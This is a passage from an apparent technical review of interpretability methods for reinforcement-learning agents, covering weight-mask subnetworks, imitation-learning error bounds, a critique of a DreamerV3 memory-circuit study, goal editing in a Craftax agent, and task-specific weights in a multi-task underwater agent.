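Imitation may also allow sparser networks. In *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler (2021) repeatedly removed the smallest weights and retrained the rest, either by RL or by imitating an expert with a KL loss. The networks trained by imitation could be pruned further before their performance dropped. Vischer and colleagues attribute the difference largely to exploration. A frozen agent no longer needs to explore, so the gap could be smaller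 for masks.

### Which states the loss covers

Both imitation losses are averages over states, and the masked agent only has to match the original on those states. They usually come from the original agent's own episodes, as *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes for policy distillation. But a well-trained memory agent never stands next to the wrong object, so its episodes contain no examples of turning around there. The mask could therefore delete every weight used only for this without raising the loss. That is acceptable if the question is which weights produce the agent's normal behaviour, but the masked agent may need those weights to recover if it takes a wrong turn.

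Liu and colleagues instead sample states directly from the task's state space. This covers rare situations, but it can also include situations that never occur, and the mask then has to keep weights for them. Direct sampling is harder for a recurrent agent because the recurrent state must be sampled too, and most lists of 512 numbers are not recurrent states the agent could reach.

The masked agent can also collect the states itself, while the original network supplies the target outputs. This matters because the masked agent's actions determine what it observes next, so even one action that differs from the original network's can lead it to states it wasn't trained on.

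### How disagreements compound

In the hallway example, a Q-value error of 0.01 makes the masked agent turn left and face the wall. There it correctly turns back. If its recurrent state has hardly changed, it is now in the same situation as before and turns left again. It repeats this until time runs out and earns zero, while the original agent earns 0.82. The two agents disagree at one of the 20 steps (5%) on the original agent's path, but at nearly half of the steps on the masked agent's path.

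Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get in general. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the imitator chooses a different action, averaged over the states the original visits, and let each of $T$ steps cost between 0 and 1. With $C$ for the expected total cost, the bound is

$$C(\pi_m) \le C(\pi) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

The agent has $T$ chances to make a first mistake, each with probability about $\varepsilon$, and a mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps. For $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the extra loss is at most 10 out of a possible 100. For $T = 1{,}000$, the bound is 1,000, which is the worst possible total, so it guarantees nothing. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes problems in which the loss does grow quadratically,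 so the growth is not just a weakness of the proof. With discounted rewards, $1/(1-\gamma)$ plays the role of $T$, and *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) shows that the quadratic dependence is again unavoidable in the worst case.

For many agents, though, the bound is very loose. It allows a mistake to lose up to 1 at every later step, but the memory agent receives only one reward per episode, so a mistake can reduce its return by at most 0.82 in total. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and a 20-step path, the masked agent leaves the original's path in at most 2% of episodes, for an expected loss of at most about 0.016.

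The bound is also loose if the original agent could easily recover from a mistake. Ross and colleagues define $u$ as the largest cost of one wrong action, assuming that the original takes over afterwards, and show that the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$. In this bound, however, $\varepsilon$ is the disagreement on states the imitator itself visits. This matters in the hallway loop, where each cycle wastes only two steps but the masked agent keeps making the same mistake.

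Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy doesn't have to grow with the horizon, provided the loss is based on log probabilities, the total reward is bounded, and the policy class has controlled complexity, for example by sharing parameters across time steps. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer episodes didn't make imitation worse.

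Their main analysis also assumes that the imitator can represent the original policy. A mask that keeps every weight can do this exactly, but one that keeps one weight in a thousand may not. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) showed in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when the imitator is too limited, error can grow with the horizon again, even if the imitator can represent a good policy. More data doesn't remove this problem. The original agent can generate as many training episodes as needed, so the limits of the sparse network are probably a greater concern for masks than a shortage of data.

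The worst case is more severe for agents with continuous actions, such as robot arms. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that their errors can grow exponentially with the horizon. Experimental results are mixed. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, slightly changed single actions at many points in twelve simulated manipulation tasks. In most cases it was unclear whether the resulting deviation grew or shrank, but growth was more common among the clear cases. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), however, compounding errors played a significant role only with the smallest training set, of 100 demonstrations. Neither paper used masks, so one has to run the masked agent to measure how much its errors compound.

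The standard remedy is to train on the states that the imitator itself reaches. Ross and colleagues do this with an algorithm called DAgger. They run the imitator, ask the expert what it would have done in each state reached, add the answers to the training data, and train again. Answers from a human expert can be expensive, but here the expert is the unmasked network, which needs one forward pass per answer.

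Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues (2019), in *Distilling Policy Distillation*, compared three sources of training states in 1,000 random grid worlds. Students that collected their own states reached the original agent's return in about a third as many steps as students trained on the original's states, and about a tenth as many as students trained on uniformly sampled states. These students stored a separate policy for each state, so nothing they learned in one state carried over to another. A mask entry affects all states, so the advantage could be larger or smaller for a masked agent.

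When the masked agent is trained on the states it visits, changing the mask changes which states those are, but the usual update ignores this effect. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that such an update is generally not the gradient of any loss, and gave an example in which adding the task's reward makes the policy oscillate forever. In the example, the original agent can distinguish two states that the student can't. The same could easily happen to a sparse subnetwork that has lost some of its inputs. They restore a proper gradient by treating disagreement between the two policies at the next step as a negative reward.

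### Errors in the recurrent state

A recurrent agent has a second feedback loop because its recurrent state comes from its own earlier computations, even if it receives exactly the observations that the original received. The same mask applies at every step, so the effects of a small change in how the state is updated can accumulate. If one number in the recurrent state holds the cue and the original keeps 99% of it per step, 90% of the cue is left after 10 steps and 61% after 50. A mask that lowers the retention to 95% per step leaves 60% after 10 steps and 8% after 50. The masked agent might still choose correctly after a short hallway but fail after a long one.

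The training procedure can hide this drift. If the researcher copies the original network's recurrent state into the masked network before every step, errors don't accumulate across steps and the loss stays small. Letting the masked network carry its own state through the whole episode exposes the drift. Training then has to backpropagate the gradient from the fork to the step where the agent observed the cue.

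Averaging over steps can also hide a large drop in return. If only the turn at the fork depends on the cue, a masked agent without memory can still match the original at the other 19 of 20 steps, and at the fork half the time. It agrees with the original on 97.5% of actions, but its return is 0.41, compared with 0.82 for the original. Giving more weight to the decision at the fork would help, but this requires knowing in advance which decision needs the memory.

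### What "full task performance" leaves open

*Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* describes its subnetworks as retaining "full task performance". That matters for the claim of sufficiency, but agents with the same average performance can behave differently. The original memory agent reaches the right object at step 20 in every episode and earns 0.82. A masked agent that took different routes, reaching the object at step 10 in 90% of episodes and failing in the rest, would earn 0.819 on average.

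Fidelity can even require a lower return. Czarnecki and colleagues trained students on an agent whose preferred action they had reversed in a quarter of states. Students that copied the agent fully ended with 2 to 4 points, while those that followed it only where its expected return was higher than their own reached about 7. A mask that removes a flawed agent's mistakes removes part of what the researcher is studying, so a score well above the original's is also a warning. For example, some students trained by Rusu and colleagues reached 155% of the original agent's score on Q\*bert.

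A poor agent's performance is also easy to preserve. If the original agent never learned to use the cue and earns 0.41 by guessing, any subnetwork that walks to the fork and guesses will match it. Liu and colleagues' underwater agent had a largely suboptimal policy, and its subnetworks performed comparably. A report should therefore give the returns for the original agent, the subnetwork and guessing, not only the ratio of the subnetwork's return to the original's.

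Average returns also need a measure of spread. Vischer and colleagues give means and standard deviations over 5 to 15 training runs. Results can vary between masks trained on the same agent and between separately trained agents. Only repeating the whole procedure on separately trained agents shows whether a result holds for more than one agent. The number of test episodes also matters. If the masked memory agent fails in one episode out of twenty, its average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 0.018, while the true shortfall is only 0.041. Running the masked and unmasked agents from the same starting positions with the same random numbers makes such differences easier to detect. Goyal uses this kind of pairing to isolate the effect of a changed action.

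Action agreement can reveal differences that returns hide. It should be measured on the states each agent visits, with a separate figure for decisions that depend on memory. Full agreement may be too strict a requirement. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, found that a single training update changes a typical Atari agent's preferred action in about 10% of states. Late in training the figure was still about 5%, although performance had stopped changing. By this measure, a masked agent with 95% agreement differs from the original about as much as the original would after one more update. But the memory agent above had 97.5% agreement and no memory, so where agents disagree matters more than how often.

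The last check is to test the subnetwork on layouts that were not used to train the mask. Rusu and colleagues started their Atari tests from positions reached by human players, because an agent in a nearly deterministic game could otherwise succeed by repeating memorised sequences of actions. The equivalent for the memory agent would be to test both the subnetwork and the original agent on longer hallways and new pairs of objects. If the original agent fails on these layouts, a faithful subnetwork should fail in the same way.

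## Memory circuits in the DreamerV3 agent

*Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, a spotlight paper at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop on mechanistic interpretability, claims that DreamerV3 relies on sparse memory representations and that subnetworks with as little as 0.16% of its parameters keep full task performance. It also claims that these circuits emerge early in training and can improve undertrained agents, and that gradient-based edits using the circuits change the agent's behaviour with an average success rate of 90%.

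The public abstract does not specify the environment, the modules the masks cover, the denominator of the 0.16%, the number of training seeds or any controls. These details, along with how DreamerV3 works, determine what the four claims show.

### How DreamerV3 stores and uses a cue

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, built DreamerV3 from three networks that learn at the same time. The world model predicts what will happen, the critic estimates future reward, and the actor chooses actions. At each step the world model computes

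$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t).$$

Here $h_t$ is the recurrent state, $a_{t-1}$ the previous action and $x_t$ the current observation. The encoder $q$ samples a compact code $z_t$ for the observation from a distribution that depends on $h_t$ and $x_t$. The actor and critic receive only $h_t$ and $z_t$. Information about a cue that is no longer in view can therefore reach the actor either directly from $h_t$ or through the encoder and $z_t$.

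Other parts of the world model reconstruct the observation and predict the next code, the reward and whether the episode continues. Training makes these predictions more accurate, which favors retaining past information that improves them. In the memory task, only the matching object earns a reward, so the world model can't predict the reward at the fork unless $h_t$ still holds the cue. The actor's loss adjusts only the actor, which has to learn to use whatever the world model has stored.

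The actor and critic learn from imagined trajectories. The world model starts from a state in the agent's stored experience and predicts the results of the actor's actions over 16 steps, and the critic estimates the rewards after that. An imagined trajectory can start just before the fork with the cue already in $h_t$, so the actor can train on the last turn without first going down the hallway. In the real environment, the encoder, the recurrent layer and the actor run once per step, and the actor samples an action without looking ahead.

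In a standard GRU, each number in the recurrent state changes according to

$$h_t = (1-u_t)\,h_{t-1} + u_t\,c_t,$$

where $c_t$ is a new candidate value and the gate $u_t$, between 0 and 1, controls how much of it enters. The gate is the sigmoid of a weighted sum, which has to stay near −4.6 for the gate to be 0.01 and preserve 99% of the old value at each step. If a mask deletes weights that contribute −1.65 to this sum, the gate opens to 0.05, which is enough to lose most of the cue in a long hallway. If the sum is zero, the gate is 0.5 and the cue is practically gone after ten steps. A subnetwork therefore needs weights or biases that keep the gate closed, in addition to those that write the cue and read it.

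The MiniGrid memory task, in which the cue is a ball or a key, would suit a study of this kind, but Sobotka and colleagues don't state in their abstract whether they used it. According to the Farama Foundation, the agent also receives a mission text, but this is only an instruction to go to the matching object, so it doesn't reveal the cue. An earlier project on this task, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, studied a transformer trained on recorded episodes and reported no well-understood circuits at that point.

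### Sparse memory representations

The first claim probably means that only a few of the numbers in the recurrent state carry the cue, though the abstract gives no definition or figure. One could test this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the cue from the recurrent state while the agent walks down the hallway. If a probe that uses five of the 512 numbers predicts the cue as well as one that uses them all, those five are enough to identify it.

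The agent might need only a few numbers, because it only has to remember "ball" or "key". *The Cue or not the Cue?* also uses linear probes, to test whether recurrent networks keep the original cue value during a delay or reduce it to a binary code of this kind. In *Investigating the Understanding of Spatio-temporal Information in World Models*, Nonaka, Imadate and Ogawa (2024) had already looked for neurons in DreamerV3 that encode space and time.

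Probes on an agent's activations should be compared with probes on the raw observation. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes experiments on an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Probes on the agent's activations accurately predicted things like the next item it would gather, but so did probes on the raw observation, because the observation usually made the best next step obvious. This is less of a problem in the memory task, because the hallway looks the same after either cue. A probe on the observation should therefore perform at chance there, unless the agent walks differently after seeing a key than after seeing a ball.

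Even then, the actor might not use the numbers that the probe found, because the world model uses the cue for its own predictions and could store copies that don't affect the actor. A stronger test would copy the candidate numbers from an episode with a ball into the same step of an episode with a key. If the agent then goes to the ball, the actor uses these numbers. As a control, copying a random set of the same size should not change the agent's choice. Setting the numbers to zero would be less informative, since many kinds of damage can lower the return, but few would consistently send the agent to the other object.

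Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, give a more detailed account of another recurrent agent, which plays the box-pushing game Sokoban. The agent stores planned moves in particular channels of its hidden state. High activation at a location means that the agent will push a box there in that channel's direction. The researchers also found that the weights between these channels encode the change in position that a move causes. A similar account of DreamerV3 would identify the numbers that hold the cue and explain how the weights keep it there.

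### Full performance with 0.16% of the parameters

Sparse weights do not imply sparse memory, because a subnetwork with very few weights could still spread the memory over the whole recurrent state. If the study used the 8.7-million-parameter version of DreamerV3 and counted every parameter, 0.16% would be about 13,900 weights, enough for 27 into each of 512 recurrent units.

The phrase "as little as" also means that 0.16% is the smallest fraction the researchers found, which may not be typical. The abstract gives no average or spread across agents or masks.

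Some of the sparsity may come from deleting parts that don't run when the agent acts. These are the decoder, the critic, and the predictors of the reward, the next code and the end of the episode. A mask can delete them all without changing the agent's actions. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) uses a version of DreamerV3 for MiniGrid with 17 million parameters in the world model and 1.8 million in the actor. If the 0.16% is a fraction of all the parameters in an agent like this, many of the deleted ones had no role in the agent's actions. If the mask covers only the recurrent layer, the figure is more informative about the memory, but the encoder and actor may still be complete.

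If the result holds, the subnetwork is sufficient for the task. This does not isolate the memory, because the subnetwork also has to recognise objects, walk down the hallway and turn. To separate memory from these other abilities, one could train a second mask on a version of the task in which the cue stays in view. Weights in the first mask but not the second would be candidates for storing the cue.

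Random masks of equal size, the most obvious control, are too easy to beat at this sparsity. A network with two hidden layers of 512 units has $512^2$, or about 262,000, paths from any one input to any one output. Each path uses three weights and survives with probability $0.0016^3$, so a random mask leaves an average of about 0.001 intact paths per input-output pair, and the agent would barely respond to its observations. A harder control would keep the largest weights in each layer, in the same number as the learned mask keeps there. If this rule also gave full performance, the learned mask would add little.

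Full performance doesn't show that the world model still works either. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested DreamerV3 and two other agents on three simple control tasks. They started each world model at the beginning of a recorded episode and gave it the recorded actions but no further observations. They compared its predicted internal states with the ones it inferred from the real observations. DreamerV3 could earn high reward even when its predictions were inaccurate after only a few steps. This is possible because the actor receives a new observation at every step and doesn't plan with the predictions.

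A masked DreamerV3 agent could likewise keep its return while losing the ability to predict. That loss is acceptable if the circuit is only meant to explain how the agent reaches the right object, but a circuit for the world model's memory should still support the model's predictions. One could test this by connecting the original reward predictor to the masked network's recurrent state and checking whether it still predicts which object earns the reward.

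### Circuits in undertrained agents

The third claim is that the sparse circuits emerge early in training and that applying them as binary masks can "retroactively improve undertrained models". The abstract doesn't give the procedure, the size of the improvement, or the points in training that the researchers compared. The word "retroactively" suggests that they took masks from a more fully trained agent and applied them to earlier copies of it.

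Removing weights can improve an agent if the weights it needs are already in place and others interfere with them. Suppose that, at the fork, the memory route in an early copy adds 0.3 to the score of the correct turn, but poorly trained connections elsewhere add 0.5 to the score of the wrong one, so the agent turns the wrong way. A mask that deletes the interfering connections makes the agent turn correctly without changing any of the remaining weights.

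DreamerV3's design makes this plausible because reward prediction can train the world model to hold the cue before the actor has learned to use it. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* reports that when DreamerV3 learns several MiniGrid tasks in sequence, the actor loses its old behaviour while the world model retains what it learned. This forgetting happens between tasks rather than within an episode, but it shows that the world model can hold information that the actor fails to use.

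The improvement is also ambiguous evidence, because choosing which weights to delete can itself train the network. A mask trained to imitate an undertrained agent would mostly reproduce its mistakes, so the improvement probably comes from a training target other than that agent's own outputs, or from a mask trained on a later copy of the agent. Either way, the mask adds information that the undertrained agent may not have had.

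Testing an agent with a mask from another seed would help distinguish these explanations. The order of the hidden units is arbitrary, so unit 17 in one agent has no particular relation to unit 17 in an agent that started from different random weights. A mask that selects a specific memory circuit should therefore fail on the other agent. If it helps there too, the benefit must come from something more general, such as removing most of the weights from a noisy layer.

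Early emergence also needs a separate measure, such as the number of weights shared by masks trained at different points in training. Two unrelated masks that each keep 0.16% of 8.7 million weights would share about 22 of their 13,900 weights by chance. A much larger overlap would suggest a stable circuit, but weights that start out large often stay large, and masks may keep them only because of their size. The random masks used for comparison should therefore contain weights similar in size to those in the trained masks.

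A second option is to compare returns over time. If a subnetwork of an early copy of the agent earns clearly more than the 0.41 expected from guessing, while the full copy still does no better than guessing, then a usable memory route was present before the agent's behaviour showed it. The mask should be trained without the later agent, because training with it could introduce the later agent's solution.

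### Editing the agent through its circuit

For the fourth claim, Sobotka and colleagues used the circuits to edit the agent after training. The abstract calls the approach gradient-based but gives no formula. In its simplest form, an edit of this kind would update only the weights that the mask keeps:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\; m \odot \nabla_w L_{\text{edit}},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $L_{\text{edit}}$ is low when the agent shows the new behaviour. The other weights stay in the network with their old values.

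The 90% is an average edit success rate, but the abstract doesn't define a successful edit, and the definition can change the rate a lot. Suppose one edit is meant to send the agent to the ball after either cue, and another is meant to always send it to the object that doesn't match the cue. With equally many ball and key episodes, three possible agents would score as follows.

| Agent after the edit | Edit 1: always go to the ball | Edit 2: go to the object that doesn't match |
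|---|---|---|
| Unchanged: goes to the matching object | 50% | 0% |
| Always goes to the ball | 100% | 50% |
| Goes to the object that doesn't match | 50% | 100% |

An agent can score 100% on the first edit by ignoring its memory. The second edit requires the agent to use its memory in a new way, so a 90% success rate on edits of this type would be much stronger evidence that the circuit handles the cue.

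The most important control is to train the same number of weights from the same layers but outside the circuit, using the same loss and number of steps, and compare success rates. Gradient descent can often find some way to change an output when it has thousands of weights to adjust. If edits outside the circuit also worked 90% of the time, the success rate would not be evidence about the circuit specifically. Even if edits to the circuit worked clearly more often, this would show only that the behaviour is easier to change through those weights, not that they normally produce it.

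An edit to all the weights might succeed just as often as an edit to the circuit, but also make the agent slower or worse at finding the fork. The circuit's advantage would then be fewer side effects. Measuring that advantage requires knowing how much the edited agent's other behaviour changed, and the abstract gives no figure for this.

### Editing goals in a Craftax agent

The Craftax experiments are the closest comparison. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained for a billion steps. The researcher first tried to redirect it by adding directions found by the probes to its activations, but this didn't make it pursue other goals. Editing the weights worked better. The researcher fine-tuned the agent for 50 million steps with a new reward, such as one given only for killing cows or only for placing stone on water, and strongly penalized changes to the weights.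 The researcher then copied only the weights that had changed most into the original agent.

Copying 500 to 50,000 weights (0.01% to 1% of the total) was enough for the original agent to do as well on the new reward as the fully fine-tuned one, averaged over 1,000 episodes.

The 0.16% in the DreamerV3 study lies within this range, but the two figures measure different things. The edited Craftax agent keeps all of its other weights and needs them to walk, fight and survive, so the 500 copied weights could not play the game alone. They show how small a change can redirect an agent, but the network that carries out the behaviour could be far larger. The penalty on weight changes probably also made the edits sparser than ordinary fine-tuning would have.

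*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* fine-tuned the same agent five times on each reward, using different environment seeds, and found substantial overlap between the weights that changed most. Five random sets, each containing 0.5% of the weights, would have almost none in common. Because all five runs started from the same agent, their weights can be compared directly, unlike those of agents trained separately from scratch.

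The weights for hunting zombies overlapped strongly with those for hunting skeletons, as expected for two tasks that need similar skills. When the researcher copied the weights for two goals at once, averaging any that both sets contained, the agent mostly pursued both. This suggests that the sets are at least partly separate, although the researcher did not run a control that copied the same number of less-changed weights.

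The researcher nevertheless considered the results inconclusive about whether the agent has editable goals. The copied weights might change how the agent evaluates its options, or they might only strengthen simple reactions, such as mining coal whenever coal is near. The weights also seemed tied to particular goals from the agent's training, with no common set that could be redirected to an arbitrary new goal. The same question applies to the DreamerV3 edits. An agent trained on the memory task already knows how to walk to either object, so an edit that sends it to the other one may only reverse the last turn, without changing how the agent stores the cue.

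## Shared and task-specific weights in a multi-task agent

For an agent that can do several tasks, researchers can train a separate mask for each task on the same frozen weights and compare the masks. Weights that every mask keeps may carry skills common to all the tasks, while weights that only one mask keeps may be specific to that task. Liu and colleagues did this with their underwater agent, using tests that Csordás and colleagues developed for supervised networks.

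### Comparing two masks

Let $A$ and $B$ be the sets of weights that two masks keep. Csordás and colleagues measure their overlap with intersection over union (IoU) and intersection over minimum (IoMin):

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}, \qquad \text{IoMin} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\min(|A|, |B|)}.$$

IoU and IoMin are both zero if the masks share no weights and one if the masks are identical. They differ when one mask is much larger than the other. In an experiment described below, a mask for multiplication kept 3.8 times as many weights as a mask for addition. Even if every addition weight were also a multiplication weight, the IoU would be 1/3.8, or about 0.26, while the IoMin would be 1.

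Overlap also depends on how dense the masks are. Two random masks that each keep a fraction $p$ of the weights have an expected IoU of about $p/(2-p)$. This is 0.74 for masks that keep 85% of the weights but almost zero for masks as sparse as those in the DreamerV3 study, so a measured IoU needs to be compared with the value expected from random masks of the same density.

Csordás and colleagues base their conclusions on performance where they can, because nobody knows how much sharing to expect. They run the network with the mask for one task and test it on the other. If it still performs well, the weights for the first task are sufficient for the second. They also use the inverted masks introduced earlier, which delete only the weights selected for one task. If the network still performs well on the other task, that task didn't need any of the deleted weights. But deleting a few vital shared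 weights is enough to make both tasks fail, so failure on both doesn't show whether the tasks share 5% of their weights or 95%.

### Addition, multiplication and repeated addition

In the first experiment, a network adds or multiplies two numbers modulo 100. Both operations use the same input and output units, and an extra input specifies which one to perform. This tests whether the network uses different weights for different functions. The second experiment is the double addition described earlier, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair of numbers. Both pairs require the same function, so a network could use fewer weights by sharing one adder.

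| Network | Mask trained on | Mask: own task / other task | Inverted mask: own task / other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | addition | 100% / 0% | 13% / 69% |
| Feed-forward | multiplication | 100% / 1% | 17% / 20% |
| Recurrent | addition | 100% / 3% | 2% / 6% |
| Recurrent | multiplication | 100% / 2% | 2% / 1% |
| Feed-forward | first pair | 100% / 1% | 20% / 94% |
| Feed-forward | second pair | 100% / 1% | 21% / 92% |

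With only the weights that a mask keeps, the network can do that mask's task but not the other one. Inverting the addition mask, which deletes the addition weights and keeps the rest, leaves the feed-forward network with 69% accuracy on multiplication, but the recurrent network can then do neither operation. Deleting the weights for one pair of numbers hardly affects the other pair, even though the two computations are identical.

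Csordás and colleagues conclude that how much two tasks share weights depends more on whether they use the same inputs and outputs than on how similar the tasks are. Addition and multiplication share weights most in the input and output layers. The two addition tasks, which use separate inputs and outputs, share few weights in any layer, so the network has learned addition twice.

To check that their method could detect sharing, they copied the input and output weights for one pair over those for the other. The hidden layers then received no information about which pair was in use, and the masks shared almost all of the hidden weights. The first and last layers still counted as unshared, although they contained identical copies, because overlap measures compare the positions of weights rather than their function.

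Inverting a mask can also fail to reveal weights that a task uses. When Csordás and colleagues inverted the masks only in the hidden layers and left the input and output layers unmasked, the feed-forward and recurrent networks got around 90% on both pairs, including the pair whose hidden weights the inversion had just deleted. The networks apparently contained spare routes that worked without those weights, but they may still use the weights for that pair when intact.

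### When overlap and performance disagree

Work on language tasks also supports reporting overlap and performance together. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained masks over the activations of a transformer that performs ten string-editing operations. The circuit for repeating a string got 90% accuracy on copying, but the circuit for copying couldn't repeat a string. IoU is the same in both directions, so it can't show this asymmetry. The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its ends and shifting it had some of the highest overlaps, with IoUs of 0.36 to 0.42, but did comparatively badly on other operations.

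Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared circuits for ten tasks in five language models and found that performance sometimes suggested closer links between tasks than circuit overlap did. They suggest that several tasks may rely heavily on a few shared connections, in which case low overlap doesn't imply independent mechanisms.

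The score also depends on the test cases. Mondorf and colleagues ran the copy circuit on the swap task and compared its outputs with the full model's. The circuit scored 0.64 out of 1 over all positions in the string, but only 0.01 at the positions where copying and swapping give different results. For an agent, the corresponding test would use only the steps where two tasks call for different actions.

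### One mask per task in an underwater agent

In a study presented at the OCEANS conference in Sanya in May 2026, Liu and colleagues masked a pretrained agent from *Contextual Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Reef Monitoring* (Laux, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The agent is a feed-forward Q-network trained with double DQN, which uses two copies of the network to limit overestimation of Q-values. Its input is the observation joined to a one-hot context, in which the entry for the current task is one and all others are zero.

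Liu and colleagues used two environments. In a MiniGrid world, the agent has to reach objects of the right colour without hitting walls or objects of other colours. In the underwater simulator HoloOcean, it steers a torpedo-shaped vehicle towards one of several species, such as crabs or shells, represented by different colours. For each task, they trained one mask to preserve the Q-values on states sampled with that task's context. They masked only the weights and left all biases (the constants added to each unit's input) in place.

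| | MiniGrid | HoloOcean |
|---|---|---|
| Weights removed | 12.82% | 33.37% |
| Remaining weights shared by all tasks | 96.84% | 98.23% |
| Remaining weights specific to one task | 1.58% | 1.45% |
| Task-specific weights that start at a context input | 81.25% | 85.46% |

The other 1.58% and 0.32% of the remaining weights presumably belong to several masks but not all. Liu and colleagues conclude that the tasks share most of their knowledge, that the agent uses only about 1.5% of its weights to tell them apart, and that it needs the context inputs to do so.

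The performance results are weaker. In MiniGrid, most subnetworks did best on their own tasks. The red and purple ones lost very little performance on their own tasks, but the blue one did poorly and inconsistently. In HoloOcean, the subnetworks roughly matched the full agent, which was suboptimal and performed about equally on every task. An agent that ignored the context and always behaved the same way could produce this pattern.

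The two papers also give different training colours for the agent. Liu and colleagues list red, blue, purple and grey, whereas Laux and colleagues trained on red, green, yellow and grey and reserved blue and purple for testing. If the agent never trained on blue, the weights from the blue input never received a gradient and still have their random starting values. This could explain the poor blue mask, but the weights from the purple input would also be untrained, and the purple mask worked well.

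### What the shared weights show

The masks overlap far more than chance would predict. In MiniGrid, the four masks have 84% of all weights in common and apparently all drop the same 13%, so each keeps between about 84% and 87%. Four random masks this dense would have at most 58% of the weights in common, and all four would almost never drop the same weight.

Idle hidden units could account for much of this agreement. Liu and colleagues note that the masks removed most of several rows and columns in the weight matrices, so some hidden units contribute very little. According to Laux and colleagues, the HoloOcean network takes 44 observed values and seven context values as input, and has two hidden layers of 128 units and five outputs. That makes about 23,500 weights. If 27 or 28 units in each hidden layer did nothing, deleting their connections would remove about a third of the weights, as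 much as the masks removed in total.

The masks may therefore have removed little besides unused weights. Liu and colleagues argue that the shared weights are mostly not redundant, since the penalty would otherwise have removed them. This holds only if the penalty was strong enough, and they don't report its strength. It was probably weak relative to the rewards. A successful HoloOcean episode earns 1,000 points, and deleting a weight that shifts the Q-values by just one point adds about 1 to the squared error. By the earlier calculation for a deterministic mask, training would restore this weight at any penalty strength below 2, unless the researchers rescaled the Q-values.

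A weak penalty exaggerates sharing, and Csordás and colleagues found that networks too small for their tasks also share more weights between tasks. The MiniGrid network has only 32 units per hidden layer. Its tasks also use the same observations and actions, the condition that favoured sharing in the arithmetic experiments. One would therefore expect a high shared fraction even if the agent had no general representation of "go to the object of this colour".

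Shared weights can also be ones that any task would need. Li and Subramani (2026) studied circuits made of attention heads and feed-forward blocks in five language models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. With one of their two methods for finding circuits, deleting a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than deleting another task's circuit. They then split each pair of circuits into a shared core and two exclusive parts and deleted each separately. Deleting the parts exclusive to addition removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks. For the other five tasks, deleting the exclusive parts reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

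Liu and colleagues could run the same test by deleting the weights specific to one task from the full agent and measuring its return on every task. As in Li and Subramani's work, the control would be to delete a random set of weights of the same size from the same layers. So far, the masks show which weights fall into only one subnetwork, but not whether the full agent needs them for only one task.

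### Why one-hot inputs always look task-specific

The finding about context inputs has a more basic problem. Liu and colleagues don't discuss it, but it follows from their loss and their encoding of the tasks. Hidden unit $j$ in the first layer receives

$$z_j = b_j + \sum_i m_{ij}\, w_{ij}\, s_i + \sum_k n_{kj}\, v_{kj}\, c_k,$$

where $b_j$ is the bias, $s_i$ are the observed values with weights $w_{ij}$, and $c_k$ are the context inputs with weights $v_{kj}$. The mask entries are $m_{ij}$ and $n_{kj}$. While a mask trains on task $t$, the context input $c_t$ is one and all others are zero. For the mask entry of a weight from another task's input, the gradient of the Q-value loss is

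$$\frac{\partial L_Q}{\partial n_{kj}} = \frac{\partial L_Q}{\partial z_j}\; v_{kj}\, c_k = 0 \qquad \text{for } k \ne t.$$

This is zero in every state, however large the weight is. With $l_{kj}$ for the mask logit, only the penalty remains:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial l_{kj}} = \lambda\,\sigma'(l_{kj}) > 0.$$

The logit of a weight that has no effect on the output can only fall. It starts close to zero, so it soon drops below the threshold. After enough steps, the mask for crabs therefore deletes every weight from the shell input, whatever the agent learned about shells.

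A weight from the shell input can therefore remain only in the mask for shells, so it is either task-specific or absent from all masks, never shared. Each subnetwork would depend on its own context input in any network with this encoding, as long as the masks keep some context weights, though Liu and colleagues take this dependence as a sign that context is important.

Task-specific input weights would appear even in an agent that can't tell the tasks apart. Suppose that each hidden unit's weight from the crab input equals its weight from the shell input. A unit where both weights are 0.7 receives 0.7 in either task, and the agent behaves identically in both. That 0.7 is still necessary to reproduce the original Q-values, because the bias is fixed and can't make up for it. The crab mask therefore keeps the crab weight, and the shell mask keeps the shell weight. As in the sanity check with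 copied weights, the two identical weights count as task-specific because they are in different positions.

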